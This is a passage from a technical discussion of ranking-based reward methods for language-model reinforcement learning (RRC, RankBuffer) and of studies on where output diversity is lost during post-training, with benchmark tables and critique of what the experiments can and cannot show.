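Some recent methods calculate rewards directly from a ranking of the group instead of using the reward model's scores. These methods can be designed to start training with the reward shape that Song and colleagues derived for the end of training.

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) uses a language model that compares two answers in writing and picks the better one, and turns its choices into rewards in two ways. Self-competitive ranking compares the answers in a group with one another and gives each answer 0.1 for every win. When the choices are consistent, eight answers always get 0.7, 0.6, and so on down to 0, whether the prompt asks for a story or a capital city. Anchor-guided ranking compares each answer with eight fixed answers written by a reference model and counts how many it beats. Several answers can then get the same reward, and the shape of the rewards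 can differ between prompts. For the capital question, right answers should beat all the wrong anchors, and wrong answers should rarely beat a right anchor.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to reason before answering. The ranking methods took the majority of eight votes for each comparison.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
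| Ordinary reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Probability that the judge prefers the answer | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Self-competitive ranking | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Anchor-guided ranking | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

Both kinds of ranking beat both kinds of score, so a fixed reward shape did not prevent large gains in quality, even in math. The anchor method did slightly better than either ranking. Wang, Zhu and colleagues credit the stability of its fixed anchors, but allowing ties may also have helped, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

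Reward Collapse also argues that reward gaps should be proportional to differences in quality and that counting wins achieves this, but it doesn't when the ranking is consistent. One superb story and three dreadful ones get three, two, one and zero wins, just like four stories that decline steadily in quality. The paper's correction for contradictory choices extends this problem to inconsistent rankings. It drops the weakest preference in a cycle to restore an order, so answers that may deserve a tie get evenly spaced rewards.

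*RankBuffer* (2026) reduces the computation needed for ranking by keeping an ordered list of earlier answers to each prompt. A judge places each new answer in an interval of this list, then ranks the new answers that fall in the same interval. The reward rises linearly with the final rank, from −1 for the worst answer to 1 for the best. If we ignore a bonus for following the required format, GRPO turns these rewards into the first row of advantages in the table above, for every prompt at every step.

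The method trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts from Nectar, the dataset of ranked answers behind Starling. It averaged 57.3 over four benchmarks, 3.8 points higher than the best method that scored each answer separately. On AlpacaEval 2 it scored 82.8, compared with 72.7 for GRPO with separate scores. One variant did not rank answers within intervals and instead gave all answers in an interval the same average rank. These ties lowered the score on all four benchmarks and brought the average down to 54.3. Because the same language model served as the judge in training and evaluation, part of the method's gain may come from better adaptation to that judge.

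The benchmarks for both methods measure the quality of a model's answers but not their variety. Rank rewards may reduce variety more than a verifier would. When all eight answers to a math problem are correct, a verifier gives them the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training on them doesn't change the model. A ranking gives the best answer an advantage of 1.43 and the worst −1.43 even if all eight are almost identical, so training keeps pushing the model to prefer one wording over another.

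### Which stage of training reduces variety

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) measured diversity after each step of a controlled training pipeline, separating diversity in the model's next-token predictions from diversity in its finished answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, affected the two differently from the reward-based step that followed. These measurements show where in training diversity disappears, but not whether the shape of the rewards is the cause.

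Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, describe that study as attributing the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. In their own results, the answer depends on the data. They compared three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters and released checkpoints from every stage. The Think version learned from reasoning traces written by two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader mix of sources. RL-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO) and went straight to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

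| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct are not perfectly comparable, because Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint and regained some diversity from its new data. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity but improved less, solving 50% to 61% of GSM8K's math problems, compared with 93% for Think.

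Some of the variety was lost because the models made fewer errors. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the drop remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but 83% remained on the constrained requests in IFEval. In creative writing, Think and Instruct fell from about 6.9 effectively different stories per prompt to 2.6, but a language model judge preferred their stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time.

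Neither study isolates the effect of the rewards' shape. Karouzos and colleagues come closest by comparing RL-Zero models trained with different kinds of reward. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of its diversity, and the one rewarded for working code kept 88%. But these models also trained on different prompts and tasks, so we can't attribute the difference to the shape of the rewards.

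The Olmo 3 results still limit how much reward collapse could explain in models like these. Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, before any reward entered training. The DPO stage used pairs, for which every utility function has the same best scores, and the final stage used verifiable rewards with no KL penalty. No stage of Think or Instruct used a reward model trained on long rankings, yet both lost about two thirds of their variety. GPT-4 and InstructGPT were trained with reward models, so the conjecture could still be right about them, but a loss of variety alone can't confirm it.
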